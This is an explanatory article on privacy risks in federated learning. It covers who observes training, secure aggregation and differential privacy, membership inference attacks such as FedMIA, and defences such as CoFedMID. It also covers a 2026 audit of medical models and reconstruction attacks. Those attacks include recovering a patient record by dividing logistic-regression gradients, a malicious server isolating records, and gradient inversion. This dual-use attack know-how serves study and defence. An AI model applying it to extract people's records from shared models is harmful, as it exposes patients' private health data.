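# Membership privacy and feature confidentiality in federated learning: choosing what to protect

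## How federated learning works and who sees what

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that several parties hold and do not want to pool. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes (its update) to a coordinator, called the server. The server merges the updates into a shared model, and the cycle starts again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) as a way to train models on the photos and typed text on people's phones without uploading either. Google, Apple and Meta have since built federated systems for consumer devices, and groups of hospitals and banks have built their own.

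Keeping data in place does not make them secret. An update depends on the records used to compute it and can reveal some of them, and the finished model depends on those records too. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey of the field, that the basic method has no formal guarantee of privacy. What leaks depends on who is looking and what they want to find out.

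### Four hospitals and a registry

Suppose four hospitals each keep a registry of patients treated for the same illness. Hospital A has 4,000 records, B has 3,000, C has 2,000 and D has 1,000. Each record holds one patient's age, sex, test results, treatment and outcome. The hospitals want a model that predicts relapse, and a research institute runs the server for them. *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving* (2026) describes a similar real project, in which three hospitals train a shared model to predict sepsis.

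An attacker might want to learn several things about a woman in hospital C's registry. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether her record was in the training data. Because the registry lists only people with the illness, confirming this would reveal her diagnosis. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the contents of her record. This is called attribute inference if the attacker already knows every field but one. In source inference, the attacker tries to find out which of the four hospitals held the record. An attacker can learn one of these things without learning the others. For example, an insurer could learn that she is in the registry but not her test results.

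### One training round

Avent and colleagues break a typical round into five steps.

1. The server picks the clients that will take part. With four hospitals it can take them all. With phones it samples from those that are idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights, together with a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own records, and the program shifts the weights so that the model predicts those records better.
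4. The clients send their updates, and the server combines them.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model and begins the next round.

The combining step is usually a weighted average, in which clients with more records count for more:

w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the weights after client k's local training, nₖ for the number of records at that client, and n for the total number of records. Suppose one weight in the hospitals' model is 0.500, and local training moves it by +0.10 at A, +0.02 at B, −0.05 at C and +0.20 at D. The hospitals' shares of the records are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the shared weight moves by 0.040 + 0.006 − 0.010 + 0.020 = 0.056 and ends at 0.556. The server needs the record counts for this sum, but not the identity of each sender, and McMahan and colleagues suggested that clients could send their updates through an anonymising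 network. In a group of four, however, the record count alone might identify the hospital.

In the simplest version, each client computes one gradient per round, which gives the direction to shift the weights to reduce the model's error. McMahan and colleagues introduced federated averaging, in which clients make several passes over their data before reporting, and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds. This also matters for privacy because, as Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Federation Strikes Back*, the server sees only the weights at the start and end of local training, not the steps between.

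### Phones and institutions, rows and columns

Federations of institutions and federations of phones follow the same steps in each round, but under very different conditions. Federations of institutions, called cross-silo, typically have 2 to 100 clients. These are nearly always online, the server can identify each one, and each can take part in every round. Federations of phones, called cross-device, can draw on a million to ten billion devices. Avent and colleagues estimate that the server picks 50 to 5,000 of them for each round and runs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, and that a given phone will probably take part only once. A server can therefore track how a hospital's updates change throughout training, but may receive only one update from a phone. A hospital's update is also averaged with few others, for example those of three other institutions, while a phone's is averaged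 with hundreds or thousands.

The data can also be divided in two ways. In horizontal federated learning, the clients hold the same fields about different people, as the four hospitals do. If the records formed one table, each hospital would own some of the rows. In vertical federated learning, the clients hold different fields about the same people, so each owns some of the columns. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a bank with financial data and a hospital with medical records on the same individuals. Clients in vertical federated learning exchange intermediate results instead of whole model updates, and they must first match their records, which carries its own privacy risk. Phones almost always use horizontal federated learning, while institutions use both kinds.

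### The observers

A threat model is a statement of who attacks, what they can see or alter, and what they already know. The table lists who might observe the hospitals' project and what each of them can see without further protection.

| Observer | What they see |
|---|---|
| The server | Every update in every round, who sent it, and every version of the model |
| A fellow client | Every version of the shared model in the rounds it joins, and its own data and updates |
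| An eavesdropper on the network | Updates and models in transit |
| An engineer or analyst | Whatever models the server releases, sometimes from several training runs |
| A user of the finished model | The model's answers, or its weights if the model runs on the user's own machine |

The server sees far more than any client does, but a client in a small group can still learn something about the others' updates by subtraction. Hospital A saw the shared weight rise by 0.056 and knows that it contributed 0.040, so the other three hospitals together contributed 0.016. With only two hospitals, the same subtraction would reveal each one's update to the other.

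Encryption in transit protects only against eavesdroppers, since the server has to decrypt what it receives. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) therefore treats it as a baseline to which hospitals add other protections. The users of the finished model are the hardest group to keep track of. A phone maker may install a model on hundreds of millions of devices, and anyone who fully controls one of them can read the weights.

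Observers also differ in what they are willing to do. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes such an attacker on a server as unable to deploy new code but able to store every message and analyse it later. A malicious party tampers with the process. Such a server might send out a doctored model or lie about which clients are still connected, and such a client might send a false update.

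Projects differ in how much of this they assume. In MELLODDY, a European project in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained a joint model on their trade secrets, the risk analysis covered only honest-but-curious parties. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) give two reasons in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*: auditors had checked the code, and a company that corrupted its training data would damage its own model more than its rivals'. The argument about motives is fair, but it does not cover accidents or break-ins. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a design for banks and hospitals, assumes a curious server and some clients that send arbitrarily corrupted updates because of a local fault, deliberate poisoning or a compromised machine.

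### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation, one of two protections that come up in almost every design, is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If A's update is 5, B's is 3 and their shared number is 60, A sends 65 and B sends −57. The server adds the two and gets 8, the correct total. The real protocol does this for every pair and every weight, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit like a clock, so that a masked value gives no hint of the original.

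A client that loses its connection halfway would leave its masks in the sum. The clients therefore exchange encrypted pieces of their secrets beforehand, so that a large enough group can rebuild what is missing. That group must include just over half of the clients if the server is honest but curious, two thirds if the server can lie about who dropped out, and four fifths if it can also read the memory of some clients. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017), a fuller version by the same team, proves security against active attackers. Its protocol roughly doubles the traffic for 16,384 clients and a model of 16.8 million weights. The protocol does not limit what the sum or the finished model reveals, and *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) explicitly excludes inference from the final model from its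 claims.

Differential privacy (DP) deals with what comes out of the calculation. It requires random noise in the training procedure, enough that the result would have been nearly as likely without any one unit of data. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give the standard definition. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one unit and for any set S of possible outputs,

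Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the ε bound fails. When both are 0, the output does not depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. Setting δ aside, the presence of one unit can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at ε = 10. Analysts who publish simple statistics usually keep ε below 1, while values up to 10 are common in deep learning.

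In central DP, the server adds noise after combining the updates, which protects the patients from everyone who sees the model afterwards but not from the server. In local DP, each client adds noise before sending its update. This protects the data even from an interceptor or an untrusted server, as OpenDP's *The Local Model* explains, but it reduces accuracy. The loss grows with the number of clients. If each client adds as much noise as the server would have added once, the noise in the sum grows with the square root of the number of clients, so it is twice as large for four hospitals and 100 times as large for 10,000 phones.

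A value of ε means little without the unit of privacy, which is what the guarantee covers. Suppose the registry opened a new record at every admission, and one patient had six records. A guarantee for single records would cover each admission separately, and only a guarantee for persons would cover all six together. A guarantee for whole clients would have to hide whether hospital A took part. Since A supplies 40 per cent of the data, the noise needed would obscure most of what the model could learn. On phones, each client usually corresponds to one person, and protecting whole clients is practical. Daly and colleagues report that Google had trained more than thirty language models for Gboard, its phone keyboard, with central DP and values of ε between 0.994 and 13.69.

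### Training inside sealed hardware

In the systems described so far, training takes place where the data are. In Google's newest system, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), phones encrypt their training data and upload them instead of computing updates. The decryption keys go only to programs on a public list. These programs run on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off parts of a computer that hide their contents from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders what code they are running. The programs add the noise for central DP there, and anyone can inspect how they do so.

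Under the old system, 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed to a Japanese language model over 38 days. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. In a live test, users typed as fast with an English model trained under the new system as with the production model, and the new model used a third of the production model's privacy budget.

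If an attacker breaks the hardware in this design, they find raw training examples rather than only updates, which is why Avent and colleagues had advised against sending raw examples to such hardware. Google's team concedes that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations. The operator can still see which encrypted uploads go into each round, though not what they contain.

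## Membership: whether a record was used in training

Researchers define membership inference as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who trains the model. *SoK* (Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a review of such attacks on tabular data, gives the usual rules.

1. The challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, they pick a record from the training set. On tails, they pick one from the same population that is not in the training set.
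3. The challenger gives the attacker the model and the record.
4. The attacker, who may also know what the population looks like, guesses how the coin fell.

A stricter version fixes the record in advance, and a coin flip determines whether the challenger includes it in training. This version measures the risk to one person, while Pêra and colleagues' version averages the risk over everyone. In both, the attacker already holds the record, so by winning the attacker learns whether it was used in training but nothing new about its contents.

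### Advantage and average accuracy

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker labels as members. The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is never wrong. If a fair coin decides whether the attacker is given a member or a non-member, accuracy equals (1 + advantage) / 2.

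In *De-identification is not enough*, an attacker reached an advantage of 0.47 against a model that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical notes, even though the training notes were de-identified. That advantage corresponds to being right 73.5 per cent of the time. The attack's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random member higher than a random non-member, was 0.79, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

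These measures are all averages, so they can hide the certain identification of a few people. Suppose an attacker identifies 100 of 10,000 patients without error and can only guess about the other 9,900. The attacker's accuracy is 50.5 per cent and the advantage is 0.01, which looks harmless. An attack that was right 50.5 per cent of the time about every patient would have the same scores without identifying anyone with certainty.

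The false-positive rate also matters more than the advantage when few of the people checked are members. Suppose an insurer checks 100,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are in the hospitals' registry. With a true-positive rate of 70 per cent and a false-positive rate of 23 per cent (an advantage of 0.47), it flags 700 members and 22,770 other people, so only 3 per cent of the flags are correct. With a true-positive rate of 67 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it flags 670 members and 99 other people, so 87 per cent of the flags are correct. Many researchers therefore report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

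Differential privacy limits this measure directly. Let S in the definition be the set of models for which the attacker answers "member". Setting δ aside, the definition then becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, an attacker can identify at most 0.27 per cent of the members if ε is 1, and at most 5.5 per cent if ε is 4. If ε is 10, the limit is almost 100 per cent.

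### When membership is a secret

The harm from revealing membership depends on what the members have in common. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so membership reveals the diagnosis. If a model was trained on the general population, membership may reveal nothing sensitive.

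An attacker who holds a woman's full record from the disease registry, including her treatment, already knows her diagnosis and learns little by finding out that she is a member. The danger is an attacker who holds only part of the record, such as her age and blood results, and can still tell that she is a member. Knolle and colleagues tested attacks that use partial records on emergency department data. Attacks on most patients became weaker, but some patients remained highly exposed to an attacker who knew only their age, sex, complaints and vital signs.

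Membership reveals little when a social network trains a model on all its users' accounts, because an attacker learns only that someone has an account, which is usually public. But a user might want to know whether the company trained on a particular deleted message. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, point out that membership inference can also be used to check whether a company has honoured a request to erase data.

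### Records, persons and clients

A patient may have several records, possibly at different hospitals. Record-level membership is whether one particular record, such as that of her admission in March, was used in training. Person-level membership is whether the training data included anything about her, from any hospital. Client-level membership is whether a given hospital took part, which the project may announce on its website. All three differ from source inference, which tries to identify the hospital that holds a given training record.

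Ignoring δ, a record-level guarantee of ε = 1 weakens to ε = 6 for a patient with six records, so including her records could make an outcome up to about 400 times as likely. A client-level guarantee weakens in the same way if more than one client holds her records.

In *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022) tested person-level attacks on images of handwritten letters and digits. They scattered the images of 1,750 writers across 16 clients and kept another 1,750 writers out of training. The attacker had images by the same writers that were not in the training set, and checked whether the model's error on them fell below a threshold. The attacker set the threshold using 100 writers whose membership was already known, although as few as five were enough for a fairly successful attack. The researchers then repeated the test with differential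 privacy at each level, with ε = 4.

| Unit of privacy | Attacker's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 82% | 91.9% |
| One record | 73% | 85.1% |
| One person | 65% | 81.5% |
| One client (local noise) | 51% | 41.0% |

Record-level noise protected writers least, as expected when each writer has dozens of training images. Client-level noise reduced the attacker to guessing but also ruined the model. Training on the pooled images exposed the writers about as much as federated training did, so splitting their data among clients gave them no protection.

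The attack failed on a second dataset, in which the "persons" were characters in Shakespeare's plays and the model predicted the next letter. The attacker's accuracy was 50 per cent. Person-level attacks need people whose data are distinctive, and Suri and colleagues suggest that the characters use the alphabet in much the same way, so a model trained on some of them predicts the others equally well.

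### How attackers use the training rounds

Attackers usually see an ordinary model only after it has been trained. In federated learning, they can also watch the model during training, as Bai and colleagues' survey explains. They have three main sources of evidence.

The simplest signal of membership is the loss, which measures the model's error on a record. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests membership. But an easy record has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Attackers can correct for this by training reference models, some with the record and some without, and checking which group's losses on the record are closer to the target model's.

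An attacker who sees updates can also use gradients to test for membership. A client's update is roughly the sum of the changes that its records made to the weights. The attacker uses the target record's gradient to calculate the change it would have made, then checks whether the update contains that change. In a large model, the changes from different records tend to be nearly perpendicular, so subtracting the target's change shortens the update if the record was used and lengthens it if it wasn't. Suppose a model has three weights and the update is (3, 4, 0), with a squared length of 25. If the target's change is (0, 4, 0), subtracting it leaves (3, 0, 0), with a squared length of 9, which suggests a member. If the change is (0, 0, 4), the result is (3, 4, −4), with a squared length of 41, which suggests a non-member. Other attacks measure the cosine of the angle between the update and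 the target's change, which is larger when the two point in similar directions.

Snapshots of the model from each round give an attacker more evidence than the final model alone. The loss on a training record tends to keep falling, while the loss on other records levels off sooner. One of Suri and colleagues' attacks counts the rounds in which the loss on a person's data fell. It did slightly better than their threshold attack, which needs only the final model.

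A malicious party can also interfere with training. In one attack the survey describes, a client changes the model to raise its loss on the target record. If another client holds that record, that client's next round of honest training lowers the loss again; otherwise the loss stays high.

### FedMIA: the other clients as a control group

Reference models require computing time and suitable data, and a server may not have the data. *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the clients' updates instead. Because the clients hold different records, at most one of them trained on the target record, so the other clients' updates show what an update looks like without it.

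The attacker is an honest-but-curious server that tries to determine whether a target client trained on the record. In each round, it calculates the cosine between each client's update and the record's gradient. It then fits a bell curve to the other clients' values and calculates the percentage of the curve below the target client's value. If the other clients' values average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the target client's value is 0.03, about 98 per cent of the curve is below it. The server averages these percentages over all rounds and classifies the record as a member if the result exceeds a threshold.

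The method also discards any client whose value is more than three standard deviations above the average, in case that client holds the record. With ten clients this step never discards anything, because no value among the other nine can be more than 2.83 standard deviations above their mean. Keeping an outlier probably has little effect, because it makes the target client look less likely to hold the record, and in that case the target does not hold it.

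Zhu and colleagues tested the attack with ten clients and 300 rounds on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, and on DermNet, a set of skin images. The table shows the share of members each attack found for AlexNet, an image classifier, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Evidence used | CIFAR-100 | DermNet |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, one model | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Cosine, one round | 7.3% | 9.5% |
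| Loss, many rounds | 25.3% | 22.8% |
| Cosine, many rounds | 54.7% | 41.0% |
| Cosine, many rounds, compared with other clients (FedMIA) | 67.0% | 62.3% |

Most of the gain comes from watching many rounds. Comparison with other clients adds 12 to 21 percentage points, but it did not always help. With a different classifier, ResNet18, FedMIA found 31.8 per cent of the members in DermNet, about the same as the older loss-tracking method. Against image generators, it found only 3.0 to 4.5 per cent. Some of the non-members in these tests were training records of other clients, so the results mix membership inference with source inference.

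FedMIA needs each client's separate update, so secure aggregation blocks it. Zhu and colleagues consider the overhead of secure aggregation too high for practical use, but that objection is weak for four hospitals with good connections. Lighter defences, such as adding a little noise or training on altered images, left some leakage whenever they preserved the model's accuracy.

### CoFedMID: a defence by coalition

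Some clients may want more protection than others. But if they are the only ones who defend themselves, they can become easier to attack, because their models treat their own records differently from how the undefended clients' models treat theirs. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such clients form a coalition, for example of hospitals under one administration. Its method, CoFedMID, has three parts.

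- In each round, every member of the coalition trains only on certain categories of its data. Together the members cover all categories, with as little overlap as possible. In the CIFAR-100 tests, each client's share fell from 50 categories to 20 during training.
- From the tenth round, each client brings back some of the omitted records, choosing those that improve the model most. It also discourages the model from becoming overconfident about them.
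- The clients add noise to the last layers of their models. They coordinate the noise so that it cancels when the server combines the updates, like the masks in secure aggregation.

The main tests used ten clients, 100 rounds and seven attacks. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet18, the FedMIA attack identified 12.4 per cent of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent without a defence. This fell to 3.1 per cent when two clients formed a coalition and 0.5 per cent when five did. The model's accuracy, originally 46 per cent, fell by one percentage point with two clients in the coalition and three points with five. With all ten, it fell by four points, compared with 16 for a standard form of differentially private training. Local training took about 1.4 times as long on average.

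FedMIA was much weaker here than in Zhu and colleagues' own test, where it found 68.7 per cent of the members with the same classifier and images but three times as many rounds. CoFedMID did, however, withstand a stronger attack. When the clients had very different mixes of categories, FedMIA found 76 per cent of the members without a defence and 0.2 per cent with a two-client coalition. The AUC with the coalition was still 0.66, so some information leaked.

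An attacker who works out which clients belong to the coalition can combine their updates, which removes the noise. FedMIA then found 5.4 per cent of the five-client coalition's members on CIFAR-100, about eleven times as many as before. Without any defence, the same attack on the combined updates found only 1.5 per cent. Bai and colleagues call CoFedMID robust to such attackers, and the AUC of 0.55 supports this, but the defence increased the share of members that could be identified with confidence. CoFedMID also lacks differential privacy's formal guarantee, so its protection against future attacks is unknown.

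### The 2026 audit of medical models

Knolle and colleagues published their audit in *Nature* in June 2026. They did not use federated learning, but their findings apply to it because the attacker needs only the finished model's answer to a single query.

The researchers used seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin images, eye scans, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that about 100 models had seen any given record and 100 had not. They then compared how confident the two groups of models were in the correct answer for that record:

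AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence (on a logarithmic scale), calculated separately for models trained with and without the record, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the standard bell curve. If both groups have the same standard deviation, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to means about 2.3 standard deviations apart.

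Each patient's score was the highest among their records, since one identified record is enough to reveal the patient. This assumes the worst case, in which the attacker holds the most revealing record. Chance can also raise the maximum slightly for a patient with twenty mammograms, but not close to 1.

Measured across all records, the attacks did little better than guessing. But in every dataset, a small group of patients was highly vulnerable, some with scores close to 1. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle told Physics World, in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Pêra and colleagues also found that attacks on tabular data were generally weak but still exposed many of the records with a unique combination of values.

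Larger models exposed more people. On the skin images, nobody had an AUC of 0.95 or higher with the smallest model, compared with about one in ten people with the most accurate model. That dataset does not identify patients, so the researchers counted each image as one person.

Knolle and colleagues compared groups of patients by checking which were over-represented among the most vulnerable 1 per cent of records in each dataset. The last column below converts their figures into the share of each group's records that fell into this 1 per cent. A group with average risk would have a share of 1 per cent.

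| Dataset and group | Over-representation | Share of group in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency records: Black patients | +31% | 1.3% |
| Emergency records: patients on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes | +126% | 2.3% |
| Emergency records: patients with cancer | +18% | 1.2% |
| Mammograms: benign finding | +60% | 1.6% |
| Mammograms: finding suspicious of cancer | +1,179% | 12.8% |
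| Mammograms: almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% | 1.9% |
| Mammograms: extremely dense breasts | +755% | 8.6% |

Women with suspicious findings were among the most exposed, even though the mammogram models were trained to predict breast density, without tumour labels. Groups that made up less than a fifth of a dataset were the most likely to be over-represented among the most exposed records. But group size correlated only weakly to moderately with risk, so rarity explains at most part of the difference.

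The researchers also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, using a third public model as a reference and training none themselves. The attacks reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so part of this success may reflect differences between the hospitals' images.

Differential privacy lowered the risk for all patients. But when it protected single records at ε = 1, some patients' scores exceeded the guaranteed limit for a record. Knolle and colleagues conclude that full protection requires a guarantee for whole patients. Such a guarantee is harder to provide in a federation. If a patient has records at hospitals A and C, neither hospital can count them all on its own, and comparing patient lists would reveal who is in them.

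## Feature values: what a record says

In reconstruction, unlike membership inference, the attacker lacks the record and tries to recover its contents from the updates or the model. To define success, researchers choose a way to measure the error of a guess and a threshold that the error must not exceed. If x is the true record, x̂ is the guess, d measures the difference between them and η is the threshold, the attack succeeds when

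d(x, x̂) ≤ η

Suppose a woman in hospital C's registry is 63 years old, her sex is coded as 1 and her systolic blood pressure is 140, so x = (63, 1, 140). The hospitals might count a guess as successful if it has the right sex, an age within two years and a blood pressure within five points. The guess (61, 1, 138) would succeed, but it would fail if the threshold were zero. For text, researchers usually require an exact match. For images, they often use LPIPS, a neural-network score that approximates how different two pictures look to people. It is 0 for identical pictures and rises as they become less alike.

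A looser threshold also makes lucky guesses more common. If 4 per cent of patients are within the threshold of the registry's most typical patient, an attacker who always guesses that patient succeeds 4 per cent of the time without seeing any update. Only success above this rate is evidence of a leak. Differential privacy can limit the success rate, but the limit depends on how easy the record was to guess beforehand.

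### Attribute inference and imputation

In attribute inference, the attacker knows all but one field of a record and tries to infer the missing one. For example, an insurer that knows a patient's age, sex and medical bills might try to infer whether she smokes. In vertical federated learning, another company may hold the missing field.

It is often possible to infer a missing field from the known ones without any leak. Suppose researchers train a model on 10,000 volunteers, and it learns that smokers have a much higher risk of lung cancer. An insurer then enters the details of a smoker who never took part, and the model predicts a high risk. The prediction may cost this person money, but it cannot have come from their record, because the model never trained on it. Guessing a field from population patterns is called imputation, and it works equally well for people outside the training data.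 Hiding the volunteers' records cannot prevent imputation without making the model useless.

An attribute inference attack therefore shows a leak only if it is more accurate than imputation. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compared four attacks with imputation on census and hospital data. The attackers could see only the model's answers. Imputation was more accurate than three of the attacks and about as accurate as the fourth. Earlier experiments had counted every correct inference as a success, whether it came from the model's training records or from ordinary correlations between fields.

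### Property inference

Property inference reveals a trait of a whole dataset or batch. An attacker might learn from hospital C's updates that most of its patients take an experimental drug, without learning which patients do. This could embarrass the hospital or help a competitor even if every patient's record stays secret.

Averaging over many records makes reconstruction harder, but it can make property inference easier. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* with batches in which every record shared the trait the attacker wanted to infer. Larger batches increased the risk in all the attacks they studied, likely because individual differences cancel out in the average while the shared trait remains. On census data, an attacker who had only 100 sample records inferred the trait with an AUC of 0.92.

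### How a gradient can contain a whole record

Logistic regression, one of the simplest models a hospital might use, shows how an update can contain an exact copy of a record. The model multiplies each field by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability p. Let y be 1 if the patient relapsed and 0 if she did not. For one record, calculus gives

weight gradient = (p − y) · x

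bias gradient = p − y

The same factor appears in both, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns x.

Suppose hospital C trains on the woman's record alone. She relapsed, and the model had given this a probability of 0.7, so p − y = −0.3. The weight gradient is −0.3 × (63, 1, 140) = (−18.9, −0.3, −42), and the bias gradient is −0.3. The server divides each entry of the weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets 63, 1 and 140. It also learns that she relapsed, because p − y can be negative only if y is 1.

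The hospital normally multiplies the gradient by a small step size before changing the weights and bias, but the step size cancels in the division. Further training steps on the same record do not hide x either. Each step changes the bias by some number and the weights by that number times x, so the ratio of the total changes is still x.

A second record helps because the server then receives the average of two gradients, and the division gives a mixture of the two records, weighted by their values of p − y. The table shows the result when the second patient is a 47-year-old man with a blood pressure of 120.

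| Records in the batch | Values of p − y | Result of the division |
|---|---|---|
| Woman only | −0.3 | (63, 1, 140) |
| Woman and man, who both relapsed | −0.3 and −0.1 | (59, 0.75, 135) |
| Woman and man, who did not relapse | −0.3 and +0.2 | (95, 3, 180) |

In the second row, the result is three quarters of the woman's record plus one quarter of the man's. In the third, the opposite signs make it three times her record minus twice his, which falls outside the range between the two. The server has four numbers to work out six fields and two outcomes, so many pairs of patients would fit. It can rule out some pairs because ages are whole numbers and sex is coded as 0 or 1.

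Without the sex, the mixture in the second row would look like a real patient. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More Guessing* that this is a general problem for attackers who target tables. A blurred photograph is obviously a failed reconstruction, but a wrong row of numbers may look as plausible as the right one. *TabLeak* (2022), an earlier attack on tables, deals with this by repeating the reconstruction many times and treating the fields on which the attempts agree as reliable.

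### Isolating one record in a batch

The same division works in neural networks whose first layer connects every input to every neuron. In many of these networks, a neuron outputs zero unless a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a cutoff. A record that does not activate a neuron adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch activates the neuron, the division returns that record exactly.

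An honest-but-curious server has to wait for this to happen by chance, but a malicious one can arrange it. For example, it can send out a model in which one neuron responds to patients over 60 and another to patients over 65. If it sets the rest of the network so that any record activating both neurons contributes equally to both gradients, subtracting one gradient from the other leaves only the contribution of patients aged 61 to 65. If the woman is the only patient in that range, the server can recover her record by division.

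Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack of this kind in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*. The server inserted an extra layer with 1,000 cutoffs at the start of the model, and recovered 60 or 61 of 64 images exactly, even when all 64 were in one batch. But a client that inspects the model can see the extra layer, and Guo and colleagues recommend that clients always check.

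Diana, Xu and colleagues' attack alters the model's weights but not its structure. In each round, the server sets many cutoffs along one direction and uses an algebraic test to check whether the gap between two cutoffs contains exactly one record. If it does, the server can recover the record and be certain that it is correct. If the gap contains more, the server divides it further in the next round. The server needs to know the possible range of each field, but it needs no sample data. The attack recovered exact records and outcomes from large batches of tabular data, but it requires clients to compute one gradient on all their data in each round and to accept whatever weights they receive.

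### Gradient inversion as a search

Most deep networks mix their inputs too thoroughly for simple division to recover them. Attackers can instead search for an input that would produce the gradient they observed, a method called gradient inversion. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. The attacker starts with a guess, such as an image made of random noise.
2. The attacker feeds it to the shared model and calculates its gradient.
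3. The attacker compares this gradient with the one the client sent.
4. The attacker changes the pixels slightly to bring the two gradients closer, and returns to the second step.

A typical attack repeats the last three steps 10,000 times or more. It looks for the image x that minimises

1 − cos(g(x), g\*) + λ · R(x)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the guess, g\* is the observed gradient, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. R(x) is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, so it steers the search towards images that look natural, and λ sets the weight of R(x).

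The first practical attack, *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), recovered up to eight small images from a simple network's gradients. Within a year, another team reconstructed a single large photograph, and small images from batches of up to 100.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that these results depended on information a server might not have. Many image models contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using their mean and variance in the current batch. The strongest attack the researchers could test assumed that the server knew these statistics, although clients do not need to share them. When the researchers withheld the statistics, the attack's reconstructions of small images lost detail, and it could no longer produce a recognisable version of a large one.

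The attack also assumed that the server knew each image's label (its category). A server can calculate the label of a single image from the gradient, but if several images in a batch share a label, it cannot tell how many do or which ones.

Huang and colleagues tried the attack on 50 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image set with ten categories. Even with both advantages, the attack weakened as batches grew.

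| Batch size | Average LPIPS | Best LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The best reconstruction from a batch of 32 was about as close to the original as the average one from a batch of 1. As with membership, the average understates the risk to the most exposed records. Huang and colleagues concluded that batches smaller than 32 were unsafe against this attack, even with some weak defences.

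*CENSOR* (2025) tested five leading attacks in a simulated federation of more than a thousand clients and found that most worked only early in training. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because different images produce similar gradients once a model is well trained, which makes it harder to identify the image behind an observed gradient.

### Attacks on modern models and after local training

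*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested the search method under conditions that gave the attacker nearly every advantage. The server received the gradient of a single photograph after one training step and knew the photograph's label. Of the five modern image classifiers attacked at their normal resolution, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second photograph to the batch reduced the reconstruction almost entirely to noise.

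The researchers also checked whether the attacks failed only because the search was poor. They started some searches from the true image with noise added, which is far more than a real attacker would know. For three classifiers adapted to small images, the result was only as good as the starting point, which suggests that the gradient contributed little. In another test, they moved in steps from random noise to the true photograph and compared each step with ten random ones. For three object-detection models, the best random step matched the gradient better than the step towards the photograph in 88 to 97 per cent of comparisons. The gradient therefore gives almost no guidance to a search that starts from noise.

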